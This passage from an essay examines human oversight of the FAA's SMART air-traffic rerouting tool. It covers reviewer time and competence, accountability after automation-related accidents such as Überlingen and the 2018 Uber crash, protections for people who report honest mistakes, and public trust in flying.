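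Reviewers need information as well as time. A reviewer who sees only "reroute accepted by the model, saves 11 minutes" can agree or disagree with the suggestion but can't check it. To check it, the reviewer needs the reason for it, the age of the data, and preferably a source that SMART doesn't use, such as a call to the controller who has just watched two crews turn away from the storm. Nobody can look through 200 streams of data in six minutes, so the designers have to choose what to show.

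Competence requires knowing both the job and where the program tends to go wrong. An experienced traffic manager who heard about SMART three days before the launch knows the job but not the program's typical mistakes. The manager can easily learn these from past examples, if somebody has collected them.

Freedom to refuse depends partly on what happens after a refusal. If a manager rejects a SMART reroute, the flight keeps its original plan and usually loses a few minutes. Refusing is much harder for a controller who is offered a program's solution to a conflict two minutes away, because the two aircraft are still converging and the controller has to find another solution at once. Freedom to refuse also depends on how management judges refusals. If headquarters reports the acceptance rate as a sign of success, a facility that accepts 50 of 58 recommendations looks cooperative and one that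 accepts 30 looks obstructive, even if its managers were right each time.

By these tests, a controller's review can be a real check when there are hours to consider a reroute, but often isn't when the controller is approving a stream of clearances in a busy sector. A controller who clicks "accept" every 20 seconds has legal authority over each clearance but little practical control.

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the policies let agencies adopt flawed tools while appearing responsible. He proposed that agencies first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Air traffic managers are better placed to oversee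 an algorithm than many of the officials he had in mind, because they are specialists who soon see how their decisions turn out. His second requirement still seems reasonable for them, and the simulator test would meet it.

### Who takes the blame?

April McClain Delaney, who led the October letter, wanted the FAA to "explain who is accountable when something goes wrong". The lawmakers also asked how the FAA would assign responsibility if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*. The aftermath of the Überlingen collision shows that the question of who is accountable can have many answers.

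Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the Zurich control centre, had left one controller on duty with degraded equipment. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision went to that controller's home and killed him. In 2007, a Swiss court tried eight Skyguide employees and convicted four of negligent homicide. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee received a fine. The court thus held people responsible for how they had organised the work, even though they were not directing traffic that night.

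In the civil cases, a German court found in 2006 that Germany was liable to the Russian airline because it had never properly authorised a Swiss company to control German airspace. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled in 2013 before a higher court ruled. Spanish courts ordered the American companies behind the TCAS equipment to compensate some of the victims' families. Managers, a state and manufacturers all answered for parts of the same accident, but the cases took more than a decade.

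The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame usually falls on the person closest to the machine, whom she calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She suggests that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The operator often had little control over what happened, but is the easiest person to identify.

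A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits her argument fairly well. A self-driving Uber test car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Its software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had failed to do her job. But Uber had designed that job, which was to watch a system that rarely required her to intervene, and people are bad at such work.

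The Skyguide convictions are a partial counterexample, because the court held the controller's managers responsible. But the controller was already dead, so we can't know whether prosecutors would otherwise have focused on him.

American law makes Elish's worry more serious for a tool like SMART. People can sue the federal government if a controller's negligence contributes to an accident, but the statute that allows this excludes policy judgements. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to the FAA's choice to spot-check aircraft designs rather than inspect them completely. If a controller mishandled a flight that SMART had rerouted, the victims' families could probably sue over the controller's error. Suing over the decision to take SMART nationwide after 50 days would be harder. The controller would not have to pay, because federal employees are personally immune from negligence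 suits over their work, but the trial would largely be about what the controller did.

It would be better to name who is responsible at each stage before anything goes wrong. The official who signs the safety case would answer for its assumptions, the manager who sets staffing would answer for whether reviewers have enough time, and the reviewer would answer only for what they could reasonably have noticed. The company would answer for defects it knew about. Air Space Intelligence's chief executive describes the human operator as "the decider" and "the judge". This description is reassuring about who controls traffic, but it also places responsibility on someone who did not build, test or choose the software.

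### Punishment and honest reports

Agencies need to hear about small mistakes to prevent large ones, but people who fear punishment keep quiet. In 2001 Denmark passed a law protecting controllers who report their own errors. Reports to its air traffic provider rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year under the law. Most of the increase must have come from events that would previously have gone unreported.

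EU law now requires aviation organisations to protect staff who report honest mistakes, though not those who were grossly negligent or broke rules deliberately. The FAA has run a confidential reporting programme for controllers since 2008. These protections mostly bind employers and regulators, so a prosecutor may still bring charges. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court upheld a controller's conviction over a 2013 near miss in which nobody was hurt. Other Swiss controllers could reasonably conclude that reporting a mistake carries some risk.

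It can be hard to tell an honest mistake from gross negligence, and relatives of the dead may want someone outside the organisation to decide which it was. A complete ban on prosecution would have protected the Skyguide managers too. One compromise is to keep the reports out of criminal cases unless a judge finds signs of serious wrongdoing, but let prosecutors use other evidence.

Automation makes these reports more valuable. If a program suggests a bad route and a manager rejects it, no accident or delay follows, so the agency learns of the mistake only if the manager writes it down. If the manager accepts the route and notices the problem an hour later, reporting it means admitting a poor decision. Lawmakers wrote on 24 November that they had seen reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who raised concerns about the pace of the SMART rollout, according to CNA. Nobody has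 established whether this is true, but even the rumour could discourage employees from filing the reports needed for the evaluation.

### Do passengers trust it?

The same letter described Americans' faith in the aviation system as shaken. Some survey evidence supports this, though it predates SMART. In February 2025, shortly after the collision near Reagan National, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of American adults considered flying very or somewhat safe, down from 71% a year earlier.

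Attitudes to automation are less clear. When the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017, 54% said they were unlikely to board an aircraft without a pilot, and 17% said they were likely to. Passengers can easily picture such a flight, though nobody had experienced one, but their answers are a poor guide to what they think of software that suggests a different route to a traffic manager in Virginia. Many passengers probably have little idea how flow management works now.

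Public trust would also be a bad measure of whether SMART is trustworthy. Passengers can't see how many sectors it overloads, and their confidence would probably fall after any major outage, even one unrelated to SMART. They have to rely on somebody with access to the evidence. The audit House Democrats requested from GAO would cover the FAA's risk assessments, performance standards and staff training, and the auditors would not work for the agency that chose the launch date.
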